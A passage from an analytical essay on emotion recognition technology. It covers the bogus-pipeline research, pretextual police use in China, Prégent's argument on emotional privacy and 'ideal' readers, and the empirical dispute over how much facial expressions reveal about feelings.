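The extent of use in China is also uncertain. ARTICLE 19 describes many of the uses it found as trials. Taipei Times (2021), covering the same investigation, reports that Lenovo markets emotion recognition for schools and has sold education technology to more than a dozen provinces, but that the researchers could not tell how many were using it.

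### People who believe the machine

A device can also change what people do because they think it works. In 1971, the American psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced a way to study this, which they called the bogus pipeline. Researchers use electrodes to connect a participant to a machine that measures nothing, and say that it can measure the participant's true attitudes. To make this convincing, they first ask questions whose answers they have secretly obtained in advance, and the machine appears to get them right. They then ask about something embarrassing and have the participant predict what the machine will show.

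Roese and Jamieson (1993) combined 31 studies in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* and found that the bogus pipeline procedure reliably changed people's answers, in a way consistent with their trying less to look good. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output. In a second meta-analysis, *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity ...*, Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley found that more people admitted to smoking frequently under a bogus pipeline than on a questionnaire alone. The size of the effect depended partly on how the researchers presented the procedure.

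These results make sense if people decide whether to hide something by weighing the embarrassment of getting caught against how likely they think that is. The machine's real accuracy doesn't affect that decision. A police officer could therefore get admissions with an emotion reader that doesn't work if the suspect believed it did, much as interrogators have done with the polygraph. Some sellers seem to understand that emotion readers appeal to interrogators. ARTICLE 19 reports that companies have hinted to Chinese police that their products help officers get around legal protections against self-incrimination.

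The experiments differ from most surveillance, such as a camera in a classroom, because their participants saw a staged demonstration and then answered a direct question. The studies also found more candour, which helps researchers estimate how many people smoke. But a frightened suspect might confess to something they did not do, and surveys about smoking can't measure how often that would happen.

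ARTICLE 19 found that the people targeted by emotion recognition software in Chinese education, particularly young adults, mostly reported distrust, anxiety and indifference. The anxiety is what one would expect if the software intimidates people, but the indifference suggests that it doesn't intimidate everyone. Criti-hype also does more direct harm than Sharma mentions, because a critic who persuades the public that cameras can read their feelings spreads the belief that makes a useless camera frightening.

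### Cover for decisions already made

An official who already wants to detain someone may find a score useful whatever it measures. The officer at the railway station who stops the stranger on a hunch has to defend the hunch, but can point to the software if the screen shows "angry, 87%".

Sellers encourage this by presenting their products as neutral. Sharma quotes Faception, an Israeli company that claims to recognise terrorists by their faces, as calling its analysis "objective like blood testing". Andrews and colleagues call the effect "laundering". People make value judgments when they choose the labels and decide what counts as suspicious, and the program then returns those judgments as a number that looks like a fact.

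In 2021 the BBC reported that Chinese authorities had tested emotion recognition on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of this mostly Muslim minority. Its source, a software engineer who did not want to be named, said he had installed the cameras in police stations and that the purpose was to prejudge people without credible evidence. If this one person's account is right, more accurate software would have done little to protect the people being filmed, since the police did not need a correct reading.

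Pretexts are hard to prove because doing so requires knowing what the official would have done without the score. The evidence for them therefore consists mainly of incentives and sales material, and is weaker than the evidence that false positives occur. Concern about such uses also comes from within the field. ARTICLE 19 quotes Rosalind Picard, a leading researcher in affective computing and a founder of the emotion recognition company Affectiva, who said that the use of the technology in places like China "worries me so deeply" that she was holding back from some of her own work.

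### Performing the expected face

People who know that a camera is scoring their expressions can change them, and smiling is easy. In the Japanese test of Kokoro Sensor, the program was good at telling deliberate positive faces from neutral ones, so a call-centre worker with similar software above the desk could probably raise their score by smiling through every call. The employer would then be measuring how well its staff act cheerful, and the staff would have an extra task for the whole shift.

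Employers may soon have more such products to choose from. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in workers' emotions. However, many patented ideas never reach a workplace.

The research on workers is mostly about what they think of the software. In a 2023 study, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw emotion recognition as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers concluded that people might put on the emotions their employer expects partly to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews can show that this reaction is plausible, but not how common it is or how it affects people's health. Managers also required service workers to smile long before anyone sold emotion software. The software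 could add constant monitoring, with less allowance for someone having a bad day.

### Whether "impossible" claims too much

Faces carry some information about feelings, so emotion recognition is not impossible in the way that detecting "criminality" is. A scowling person is more likely to be angry, and software can tell strong pain from no pain better than chance. A ban based on impossibility might also cover pain assessment in dementia care. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, recommended a ban in federal law enforcement but, as Sharma reports, stopped short of a general one because of "plausible valuable contributions" that deserved more research.

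Arguments from complexity also fail to show that rough predictions are useless. Andrews and colleagues quote Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century critic of physiognomy, who complained that scientists could hardly say whether the sun would shine in two days' time, and thought human character must be much harder to predict. He was probably right that character is harder, but forecasters can now usually answer his question about the sun, and their forecasts are useful without being precise. Birhane's claim is about prediction "with precision", so even if it is true, it does not rule out a rough score that helps a nurse.

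Sharma anticipates some of this, acknowledging that claims of impossibility often depend on contested or philosophical arguments, leaving open which systems deserve the label, and not insisting on banning all of them. The label is easier to defend when it applies to a particular promise, such as a company's claim that it can tell what any person feels from their face in any setting. The face often does not contain enough information for that, and PainChek's makers promise much less.

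Read this way, the position is closer to that of people who want to validate each use separately, but the two sides still disagree about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Sharma cites Wang and colleagues, who studied software that predicts individuals' futures to make decisions about them. They concluded that such software is "presumptively illegitimate" until its developers show that it overcomes a list of known flaws. Applied to emotion recognition, the same rule would stop employers from using untested products on job applicants, as they often do now.

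The critics can also drop the word "impossible" and keep most of their argument. Whether the software could never work or just doesn't work yet, a wrong flag still harms a pupil, and a suspect who believes in the machine is just as frightened. But the critics would lose a reason for a permanent ban, because a company could always answer that the next version will be better. ARTICLE 19 therefore adds a second objection to its claim that emotion recognition is pseudoscientific. It argues that monitoring people's feelings is incompatible with their rights to privacy and free expression, and that objection would remain if the software improved.

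## The case that an accurate emotion reader would be more dangerous

An objection to emotion recognition that would still hold if the software improved has to explain what is wrong with reading people's feelings correctly. Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, tries to do so in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (2026). She agrees that present systems are flawed, citing the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, but asks what would happen if people had an "ideal" system that reliably inferred inner feelings in real time. It would combine data from the face, voice, behaviour and bodily signals such as heart rate, and would adjust for differences between individuals and cultures.

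This assumption is compatible with the evidence that a scowl is a poor guide to anger, because that evidence concerns only the face. Prégent adds that an ideal reader could exist even if Barrett is right that no emotion has a fixed bodily signature. Feelings would only need to be regular enough for a machine to sort them into rough categories such as anger and sadness, perhaps using different patterns for different people. Nobody knows whether they are that regular, so her conclusions are conditional.

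### A critique that expires

If parents object to classroom software only because it wrongly labels pupils inattentive, they give the vendor a reason to collect more data about their children. The vendor can agree with them, record more children, add a wristband that measures the pulse, and return a year later with software that makes fewer errors. Once the vendor has fixed the errors, the parents have no objection left.

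In her doctoral dissertation, *Emotional privacy* (2026), Prégent finds this weakness in the European Union's AI Act. She says the Act's treatment of emotion recognition focuses on technical unreliability and gives no reason to restrict a highly accurate system. Not all criticism of the technology depends on error, however. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that critics also object to the unequal power between employers and workers. The American privacy group EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* criticizes the science but also warns of mass surveillance by employers and schools. The objections about power and surveillance would still apply to an accurate emotion reader, but they have little bearing on friends who read each other's feelings, which Prégent also thinks would be harmful.

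Prégent raises the problem before an accurate emotion reader exists because of the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, institutions may depend on it too heavily to give it up. She therefore tries to anticipate the effects early.

### The work that expressions do

Prégent starts from the fact that people use expressions to do things as well as to show what they feel. A mother smiles at a toddler to encourage a few more steps. Someone gives a colleague an angry look to warn him that he has broken a rule, and two people who irritate each other smile politely so they can finish a job. Prégent calls these expressions intentional. Engineers prefer to study spontaneous expressions, which usually reveal more about feelings, but she thinks intentional ones do much more to hold social life together.

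In this argument, intentional expressions work only because other people cannot fully see what lies behind them. Observers know they may have misread a face, so they consider the situation, ask a question or give the person the benefit of the doubt. Prégent calls this uncertainty "epistemic friction". Too much of it would make a smile unintelligible, but without any, people would respond to the feeling behind it and the smile itself would make little difference.

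An ideal emotion reader would remove the friction by giving observers a diagnosis, so they would not have to interpret the expression themselves. It would also encourage them to judge an expression by whether it matches the person's feeling, when they might otherwise ask what the person is trying to do.

Prégent applies this to an apology. A man who has hurt a friend knows he was wrong and intends to behave better, but he is still irritated. He lowers his voice and looks sorry, because that is how people acknowledge a wrong. If the friend's device displays "irritation", the apology may fail even though he meant it. In her view, an apology is sincere if the speaker endorses it and acts on it over time, whatever he feels while saying it. People often forgive someone, or promise to be patient, before they feel forgiving or patient. She thinks widespread use of accurate readers would make it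 much harder to commit to an attitude before feeling it.

Her other cases involve people who hide a feeling for someone else's sake. A parent or doctor may suppress fear to comfort a child or patient, but the calm voice no longer works if a device reveals the fear. A teacher may hide frustration so that a struggling pupil doesn't lose confidence, and that effort is wasted if the device shows the frustration to the pupil. If the device shows it to a supervisor, the school may mark the teacher down for feeling irritated, even though containing the irritation was part of teaching well.

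The apology case is weaker than the case of the frightened doctor. The friend could see "irritation" on the screen and accept the apology anyway, since most people know that one can be sorry and annoyed at once. The apology fails only if the friend treats the readout as conclusive evidence about sincerity. Prégent uses the term "affective determinism" for a society that does this routinely, but an accurate emotion reader would not force anyone to think that way. A patient who learns that the doctor is afraid, however, has learned something true and perhaps important, and cannot easily ignore it.

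The apology would also fail if the device were wrong and the friend believed it. The harm comes from trust in the readout, and the bogus pipeline experiments showed that people can trust a machine that measures nothing. Accuracy would make that trust last. If an inaccurate device wrongly labels a man irritated, he can truthfully deny it, and after enough mistakes his friends will stop looking at the screen. If the device were always right, he could not truthfully deny its readings, and his friends would have no mistakes to make them doubt it.

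### Why accuracy can count against a system

Prégent argues that the harms in her cases come from correct readings of emotion, so a more accurate system would make them worse. This differs from a device like a smoke alarm, which people expect to become more acceptable as it gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer fires. She therefore says that accuracy "does not straightforwardly justify" using emotion recognition systems and may, in some contexts, be a reason for restraint. Her proposals for regulation depend on what expressions do in a particular setting.

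The qualification "in some contexts" matters because Prégent accepts that exposing feelings could protect people from someone who hides hostility behind good manners, and that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings that already have standards of evidence and accountability. In her dissertation, she suggests that an accurate reader might be acceptable in dementia care, where it could detect distress in residents who can no longer describe it. Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* adds that she thinks the technology could help detect neurological disorders early and help some people recognise emotions. Her argument gives no reason to oppose a more accurate version of PainChek, since a resident who cannot report pain has little use for the freedom to hide it.

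### Privacy for feelings

A simpler objection to an accurate reader is that people need some control over who knows what they feel. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, worried by instant photography and the popular press, asked for legal protection of people's "thoughts, feelings and sensations". Prégent reviews later philosophers who explained why this control matters. Charles Fried argued in 1968 that love, friendship and trust depend on people being able to choose what they reveal and to whom. In 1975 James Rachels extended the argument to relationships in general. People tell a doctor things they keep from an employer, and they could no longer have such different relationships if everyone knew the same things about them.

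Feelings are hard to fit into a theory of privacy based on control, because people often reveal them by accident. If every loss of control were a violation, a dinner guest who noticed someone blushing would have wronged that person. Prégent therefore distinguishes two kinds of emotional privacy. People have "actual" emotional privacy when they succeed in controlling what others can tell about a particular feeling, and "standing" emotional privacy when they are able to control this at all.

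Prégent illustrates the difference with a man called Daniel, who whispers something sensitive to a friend in a café. The friend repeats it too loudly and a stranger overhears. Daniel has lost control of that remark, but he can still move to another table. On another visit, someone drugs his drink and he starts announcing his secrets to the room, so he has lost the ability to control what he reveals. A blush is like the overheard remark, and Prégent thinks life under an ideal emotion reader would be like being drugged. The moral right she defends protects only that ability, and sufficiently strong reasons can override the right.

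Such a right could be based on the "deep self", roughly a person's stable and fundamental desires, rather than on control. Menges (2024) argues in *The right to privacy and the deep self* that others should not spread personal information about us unless this expresses, and does not conflict with, our deep self. Prégent replies with the case of Marie, a surgeon in a bitter custody dispute who arrives at work composed. The hospital's monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues and temporarily stops her from signing orders. If Marie's deepest desires include keeping patients safe, the alert may be consistent with her deep self, even though she can no longer keep her divorce out of the operating theatre.

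Marie's case is a less pure example than Prégent intends, because the monitor reports both that she is distressed and that she cannot operate. It may be right about the first and wrong about the second, so part of the harm to her may come from an ordinary error. Before relying on the alert, the hospital would need evidence that this kind of distress predicts surgical mistakes, which is a question of criterion validity. A monitor that displayed only "distressed" would test the argument better. It would still reveal to her colleagues what she had meant to keep private, but it would give the hospital less reason to stop her from operating.

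Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher who has criticised privacy objections to street cameras, would ask why any of this is new. People already read each other's faces, and he sees no difference in principle between a camera and a neighbour watching from a window. Prégent answers that many small improvements can add up to a different kind of thing, as when mobile phones became pocket computers that also make calls. An ideal emotion reader would be systematic and one-sided, unlike human reading, which is limited and open to correction. But she assumes that a fully functional reader has "by definition" passed the point where the practice changes, which is part of what Ryberg would dispute. Her case is more convincing as a point about scale, because a person with a very perceptive spouse can still hide a feeling from everyone else, but couldn't if everyone had the device.

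The debate about brain-reading technology offers a precedent for acting early. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right to mental privacy that would protect brain data and mental content from unauthorised access, although no machine could reliably read thoughts. Prégent treats emotional privacy as a similar idea for feelings. The two differ in strength, since defenders of mental privacy often present it as a fundamental right that nothing can outweigh. Those defenders also disagree about whether it should protect brain data, mental content or mental life more broadly. The choice would matter here because a right limited to brain data would not cover a camera that infers fear from a face and a pulse.

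### Whether the argument helps to sell the product

A warning about perfect emotion readers is open to the charge of criti-hype, because it could lend credibility to companies that falsely claim to have one. Prégent partly avoids this charge by stating that current systems are often unreliable and that fully reliable ones may never exist. She also gives sellers little support in Universiteit Leiden's *AI and emotion recognition* (2025), where she says that buyers are interested in people's emotions "because they assume" that they can draw meaningful conclusions from them.

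She is less careful about the future. Her dissertation says recent developments suggest that fully functional readers may arrive soon, citing commercial interest and better results under controlled conditions. Commercial interest shows demand for such readers but doesn't show that anyone can build them. The better results are also weak evidence if the systems are only learning to agree with raters, since a program that agreed with them perfectly would label the frightened doctor's reassuring smile "happy".

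She knows that this kind of ethics can drift into scenarios that have little to do with real technology. She answers that her moral conclusions depend only on the systems working, and that they also apply to imperfect systems that make feelings noticeably easier to read. Applying them to imperfect systems is reasonable but weakens the argument, because such systems leave people some of the friction she wants to protect. The teacher, for example, can still tell the supervisor that the software got it wrong, and the supervisor may believe the teacher.

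### Whether people would adapt

Prégent argues that even if people adapted to accurate emotion readers, as they have to other technologies, their new habits would not serve the same purpose as the old ones. If people accepted an apology only when a device confirmed the guilt, nobody could use an apology to commit to an attitude they did not yet feel. She thinks being able to make that commitment is part of an apology's value, which a new custom could not preserve.

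But people might instead adapt by learning to ignore the device. They could regard a flash of irritation during an apology as normal and judge the speaker by what happens next, which is how Prégent herself says they should judge sincerity. It is harder to see how a small child would learn to take comfort from a parent whose fear was on display.

There is little evidence to settle this. Prégent cites research on societies, including the Javanese, whose ideas of physical privacy are very different from those of the modern West but where people still carefully conceal part of their emotional lives. This suggests that the wish to hide some feelings is widespread, but not that people could never manage without hiding them. She acknowledges that her analysis is largely Western and conceptual, and calls for studies of how people in different cultures value emotional privacy.

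### Consent and reading oneself

Prégent accepts that people can consent to limited disclosures of their emotions. Travellers might agree to an emotion scan at an airport checkpoint in return for faster screening, because the scan is brief and nobody goes through security for the emotional exchange. She does not think consent is enough where hiding feelings is part of the activity itself, as in friendship or teaching, because other people lose something too. Consent is also hard to limit to one role. Marie may agree to monitoring as a surgeon, but the monitor will also detect her distress about the divorce.

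A person who reads only their own feelings is a harder case for Prégent. She imagines a man called Alfred, who wears glasses and a watch that track his stress. At dinner with friends, his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is talking, and two other guests see it. Prégent says that by agreeing to the monitoring, Alfred has in effect consented to "the total defeat of his own expressive ability". This seems too strong, since he can take the glasses off. The simplest explanation of what went wrong is that others could see the message, and her own remedy is private feedback that he has to open deliberately.

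The argument therefore mostly does not apply to software that privately reads the user's own emotions, like the video-meeting overlay in *FaceValue*, which shows people only their own results. It still applies to glasses that read other people, because a child with an accurate version of Superpower Glass could discover that a smiling parent was frightened. Software that only names the visible expression would not reveal the fear.

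Prégent also predicts that people who buy a reader for themselves will soon use it on others. She gives the example of a minister who apologises on television after a teenager's murder while viewers check her feelings on their phones. Commentators then discuss her score, "remorse (10%)", instead of her reasons. Prégent argues that the score would not simply expose a false apology, because officials, like doctors and police officers, often have to speak to grieving families and may need some emotional distance to keep doing it. Their words can still acknowledge a wrong and commit an institution to act. Viewers could judge that commitment by whether the minister's plan for policing follows, which a reading of her remorse would not show.

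## How much a face shows of what a person feels

Prégent's ideal emotion reader would use a person's voice, pulse and behaviour as well as their face. Most existing products rely mainly on the face. Defenders of tested uses and critics who call the task impossible disagree first about how much a face shows of what a person feels.

### Ekman's theory and the matching studies

Basic emotion theory allows for some variety in how people express an emotion. Its supporters expect anger to come with a typical set of facial movements, or prototype, from which any one episode may depart a little. An angry person might narrow their eyes, for example, although the prototype has them wide. When a face departs a lot, as when an angry waiter smiles at a customer, supporters usually explain it by something separate from the emotion, such as display rules, a culture's conventions about who may show which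 feelings to whom. Rival theories expect such variety because they hold that expressions depend on the situation. Anger at a rude stranger, for instance, may look quite different from anger at one's boss.

Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore, who lived in remote highland hamlets in Papua New Guinea. He and Friesen published a study in 1971 in which 189 adults and 130 children heard short stories about emotional events and picked the photographed face that matched each one. Ekman also asked some of the Fore to show how they would look if, say, their child had died, and played films of their faces to American students. As Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, psychologists widely took these findings as evidence that six emotions have universal facial signals.

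The results from the films are weaker than their reputation suggests. Barrett and colleagues report that 34 students watched films of nine Fore people and chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students picked the intended word for 73% of the happy faces and 68% of the sad ones, but for only 51% of the angry faces, 46% of the disgusted, 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful.

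Matching tasks also let people find the right answer by elimination. Someone who hears a sad story and sees a frown and a smile can reject the smile without thinking that the frown looks sad. In a later study, researchers tested 54 Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, using wrong options that could not be ruled out by how pleasant or agitated the face looked. The results did not support the theory.

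In any case, these tasks measure only observers' consensus. To find out whether angry people scowl, researchers have to watch people who are angry.

### Four tests for an expression

Barrett and colleagues come from different theoretical traditions, and they reviewed the evidence on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They set four tests that a face must pass before anyone can infer an emotion from it:

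- **Reliability**, here in the sense of how often the emotion comes with the predicted face, counts as strong at 70% or more, moderate at 40% to 69% and weak at 20% to 39%.
- **Specificity** means that the face appears with that emotion and not with other states.
- **Generalisability** means that the results hold in other studies and other populations, including infants, people born blind and people in small, remote societies.
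- **Validity** means that the person really was in the emotional state, according to evidence that does not come from the face.

They conclude that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and frown when sad more often than would be expected by chance. But people make these faces too rarely when they feel those emotions, and in too many other states, for the face to be a diagnostic sign of any emotion.

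In a survey Ekman ran in 2014, 119 of the 149 emotion researchers who replied said there was compelling evidence for universal signals of emotion in the face or voice. But he did not ask how much expressions vary, so a researcher could have said this and still accepted most of what Barrett and colleagues concluded.

### How often the predicted face appears

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies that measured both people's emotions and their faces. On average, the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion only about 13% of the time. Including partial expressions raised the figure to 23%, which is still weak by the thresholds above. The average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was .30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

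Two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches found something similar to the laboratory studies, whose film clips may have been too dull to make anyone's face move much. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile, the kind with raised cheeks that many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

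People make the predicted faces much more readily when someone asks them to show an emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies in which students from seven countries posed their own expressions, and the poses for anger, fear and surprise matched a common pattern moderately to strongly.

Professional actors are a harder test, because their job is to make an emotion believable in a particular scene. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given each actor a detailed scenario. In one, a biker walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The study had 839 people rate which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and three experts coded the actors' facial movements by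 hand. The actors made the predicted face with at least moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise.

The actors may not have felt the emotions they portrayed, so these photographs show how skilled people portray emotions rather than how emotions change a face. The sample was also uneven, with 128 scenarios for anger but only two for awe. Still, if angry people usually made the stereotyped scowl, actors playing angry characters should have made it more often.

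The predicted faces for fear and surprise match the emotions well in both kinds of portrayal, but poorly when people actually feel them. Of the six emotions in the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, surprise had the weakest links between feeling and face. In an earlier version of the analysis, fear was the only emotion tested whose predicted face was no more common than chance. A plausible explanation is that people make the wide-eyed gasp mainly to tell others about fear or surprise. If so, datasets of posed faces contain the clearest examples of the expressions that are least useful for detecting a feeling.

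### Why the same figures support opposite conclusions

In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), the psychologists Witkower, Rule and Tracy draw the opposite conclusion from the meta-analysis. They point out that its effects are as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of those reported in earlier meta-analyses across personality and social psychology. They also think Durán and Fernández-Dols understated the effects by leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness and by excluding studies that compare the same person at different moments.

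The two sides mostly agree about the numbers. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, which matters to a theorist who wants to know whether emotions produce expressions at all. It is much less useful to someone who has to judge one person. Suppose a security guard sees two strangers and wants to know which is angrier. If feelings and expressions both follow bell curves with a correlation of .30, the one with the angrier face is also the angrier person with a probability of

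$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.30)}{\pi} \approx 0.60$$

If a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, 60% accuracy could support a theory of emotion, but it would not justify searching someone's bag.

The complaint about excluded studies could matter for some products. If each person's expressions track their own feelings more closely than comparisons between people suggest, a device that had learned one owner's habits over a year could use that link, but a station camera recording each face for the first time could not.

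Averaging many faces also makes the connection between faces and feelings much stronger. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people watching short videos and the viewers' reports of what they felt. They used the faces to predict how the average viewer in the same country had felt about each video. Predictions from a single viewer's face had a correlation of .26 with those average feelings in the United States and .14 in Japan. When the faces of enough viewers were averaged, the correlations rose to .70 and .80.

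This happens because individual differences cancel out in the average. One American's face captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average expression. By the formula that Cowen and colleagues use, the average of ten faces would capture about 63% and the average of fifty about 89%. A film studio could therefore learn from a test audience's faces that a scene is funny, without knowing whether any particular viewer was amused. The averaged faces in this study predicted even surprise with a correlation of over .9, although surprise had the weakest link to its predicted face in the meta-analysis.

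These figures probably overstate how much a face shows. Cowen and colleagues told viewers to "use your face expressively", because some people in the pilot had said they were holding back. Cowen also works for Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-related software. On the other hand, the low single-face figures compare one viewer's face with other viewers' feelings, and a face predicted its owner's feelings better than those of a stranger. Cowen and colleagues could not say how much better faces would predict feelings in a perfect test, because they did not know how consistently individuals report their own emotions.

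### Six million videos

The study of six million videos that Barrett criticised also depends on averages. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used a neural network to label faces in videos from 144 countries with 16 kinds of expression. A second network identified the social context of half the videos from their images, and a third identified the context of the other half from their titles and descriptions. Expressions labelled "triumph" tended to appear at sporting events, "amusement" during practical jokes, and "pain" during activities such as weightlifting. Seventy percent of the pattern of associations between expressions and contexts was the same across 12 world regions.

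This is evidence against the idea that each culture invents its own expressions for each occasion. It doesn't directly show what the people in the videos felt, since nobody asked them. A wedding guest who smiles out of politeness counts the same as one who is delighted. Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

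The videos came from around the world, but the clips that trained the face network were all labelled by English-speaking raters in India. The network therefore applied one group's judgments to every region. The consistency across regions is still informative, because a network trained on arbitrary labels would not have found the same faces at the same kinds of event. But it shows only that the faces look alike to those raters, not that they mean the same thing to the people making them.

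### What else the same face can mean

Even an uncommon expression could be useful if it almost never appeared without the emotion. Suppose the full anger face occurs in 13% of angry moments but only 0.5% of other moments. If people are angry 10% of the time, as in the earlier scowl example, anyone making that face would be angry about 74% of the time. Durán and Fernández-Dols found low reliability, but whether a face can be diagnostic also depends on how often people make it for other reasons.

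The limited evidence suggests that a face shows little of what a person feels. People often produce Duchenne smiles to show friendliness or submission, not only because they are happy. Le Mau and colleagues used a computer to group the scenarios for the actors' photographs by emotional content. In one group, the actors consistently raised their cheeks, tightened their eyelids and smiled, but the scenarios evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise. When other participants judged the photographs with and without the scenarios, the scenarios affected which emotions they inferred.

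Happiness may also be too broad a category to have one expression. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and describe times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, from gratitude to schadenfreude. They then chose the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Nine of the emotions had a distinct pattern of facial movements. Eight shared a pattern with one other emotion; tenderness and triumph, for example, both came with a smile and raised cheeks. The remaining five had no pattern: admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected, and amae, a Japanese term for the pleasure of depending on someone's indulgence.

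The nine distinct patterns support emotion recognition less than they seem to, because the differences were small. The researchers called an emotion's pattern distinct if some movements were more common for that emotion than across all clips, and if the combination looked different from the others when they inspected it. Raised cheeks had one of the clearest links to an emotion. They appeared in 90% of the clips of amusement, but also in about 70% of all clips. If the 22 emotions were equally common, seeing raised cheeks would increase the chance that the person was describing amusement from 4.5% to 5.8%.

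Manokara and colleagues call their effects small and expect larger ones from comparing positive emotions with negative ones. Their method may have missed real differences, because they kept only the ten facial movements on which their software agreed well enough with a human coder. These movements can't capture tears, which are typical of being moved. The study is therefore better evidence that people express positive emotions in varied ways than that the five emotions for which it found no pattern have no expression.

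### Faces in different cultures

Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that compared how people in different cultures produce expressions. They concluded that people produce expressions in largely the same way across cultures, with some cultural differences that vary between posed and spontaneous faces. In one early experiment, Japanese and American students made similar faces while watching distressing films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students, unlike the Americans, covered their reactions with smiles. Supporters of basic emotion theory call the norm behind such masking a display rule.

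However, people in different cultures can make similar faces without those faces revealing what they feel. One of the studies in the review frightened 11-month-old American, Japanese and Chinese infants with a growling toy gorilla and frustrated them by holding their arms still. It found no clear cultural differences in the kinds of faces they made, but also no clear relationship between particular emotions and particular faces. A vendor therefore cannot prove that software can read emotions by citing the universality of facial expressions.

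Cowen and colleagues trained a model on averaged American faces and applied it to averaged Japanese ones. Its predictions were worthless, with a correlation of .01. After they adjusted for the fact that the Japanese participants moved their faces less, the correlation rose to .67. They conclude that the two groups' expressions have similar meanings but different intensities. A company would not know to make this adjustment unless it had tested its software in Japan. Only 61 people in Japan took part in the study, so the exact figures may not hold for the country as a whole.

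Evidence from remote societies would be especially valuable, because people who watch the same films may have learned the same expressions from them. Barrett and colleagues searched for studies that had measured people's spontaneous facial expressions during emotional events in such societies, and found none. The studies in the 2026 review do not fill this gap, because they mostly compare people from industrialised countries.

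Ekman photographed the Fore going about their daily lives and decided from the situation which emotion each face expressed. When other researchers showed these photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders' answers matched his no better than chance. Trobrianders also see the gasping face as a threat, whereas Ekman's tradition treats it as fear. These results concern how people interpret faces, so they cannot show whether frightened Trobrianders gasp. But they make it risky to rely on a Western observer's judgment of what someone in a photograph was feeling.

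### What would settle the dispute

Validity is the hardest of the four tests because no independent instrument detects anger. Blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and patterns of brain activity that seem to identify an emotion in one study do not recur in the next. Researchers therefore mostly ask people what they feel, although people can be mistaken about their feelings or unable to put them into words.

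Researchers also disagree about what self-reports measure. Van Heijst (2023) proposes that basic emotion theory explains emotions, understood as states in which the body regulates itself, while the rival theory of constructed emotion explains feelings. On that view, a person's report could be good evidence of a feeling but poor evidence of an emotion. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* (2025) is a reply from supporters of the rival theory. For someone deciding whether to buy emotion software, self-reports would still be the more relevant check, because they concern feelings.

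A decisive study would follow people through their ordinary lives. Barrett and colleagues recommend recording each person in many situations, measuring their face, voice and body, and collecting their own descriptions of what they experienced. To find out how often people scowl without being angry, researchers would have to ask about feelings at random moments, not only when a person's expression changes. The people coding the faces should not know what feelings the participants reported. Some participants should live in societies with little exposure to Western media.

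Learning how one person expresses anger at work, at home and among strangers could take months. If a volunteer answered eight questions a day for two weeks and was angry 10% of the time, they would report only about 11 angry moments.

Supporters of basic emotion theory would also have to say beforehand where they expect display rules to hide anger, since otherwise they could explain away any missing scowl. If people scowled in most angry moments where the rules allowed it, and rarely at other times, the theory would have passed a severe test. If their faces varied with the situation in ways the rules did not predict, the rival theories would look better.

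An employer considering the software would instead need to know from the same data whether a face reveals more than anyone could guess from the situation. Most people would guess that a worker who has just lost a promotion is upset, and a camera is useful only if it adds to that guess. The camera could fail even if basic emotion theory is right, because people have more reason to hide their anger at work than in most other places.

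## What emotion recognition software detects outside the laboratory

Software can improve on a manager's guess about a disappointed worker only if it reads faces well in ordinary conditions. Published scores can suggest that it does. *Overconfident, but angry at least*, a study of adults' expressions, justifies its use of FaceReader by citing 88% accuracy on two standard sets of pictures, on which people scored 85%. It also cites the developer's own figure of 96% for a later version.

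The 88% figure measures agreement with the labels on posed pictures. Matching raters' judgments of spontaneous expressions is harder for software, and matching people's own reports of what they felt is harder still.

### From posed pictures to spontaneous faces

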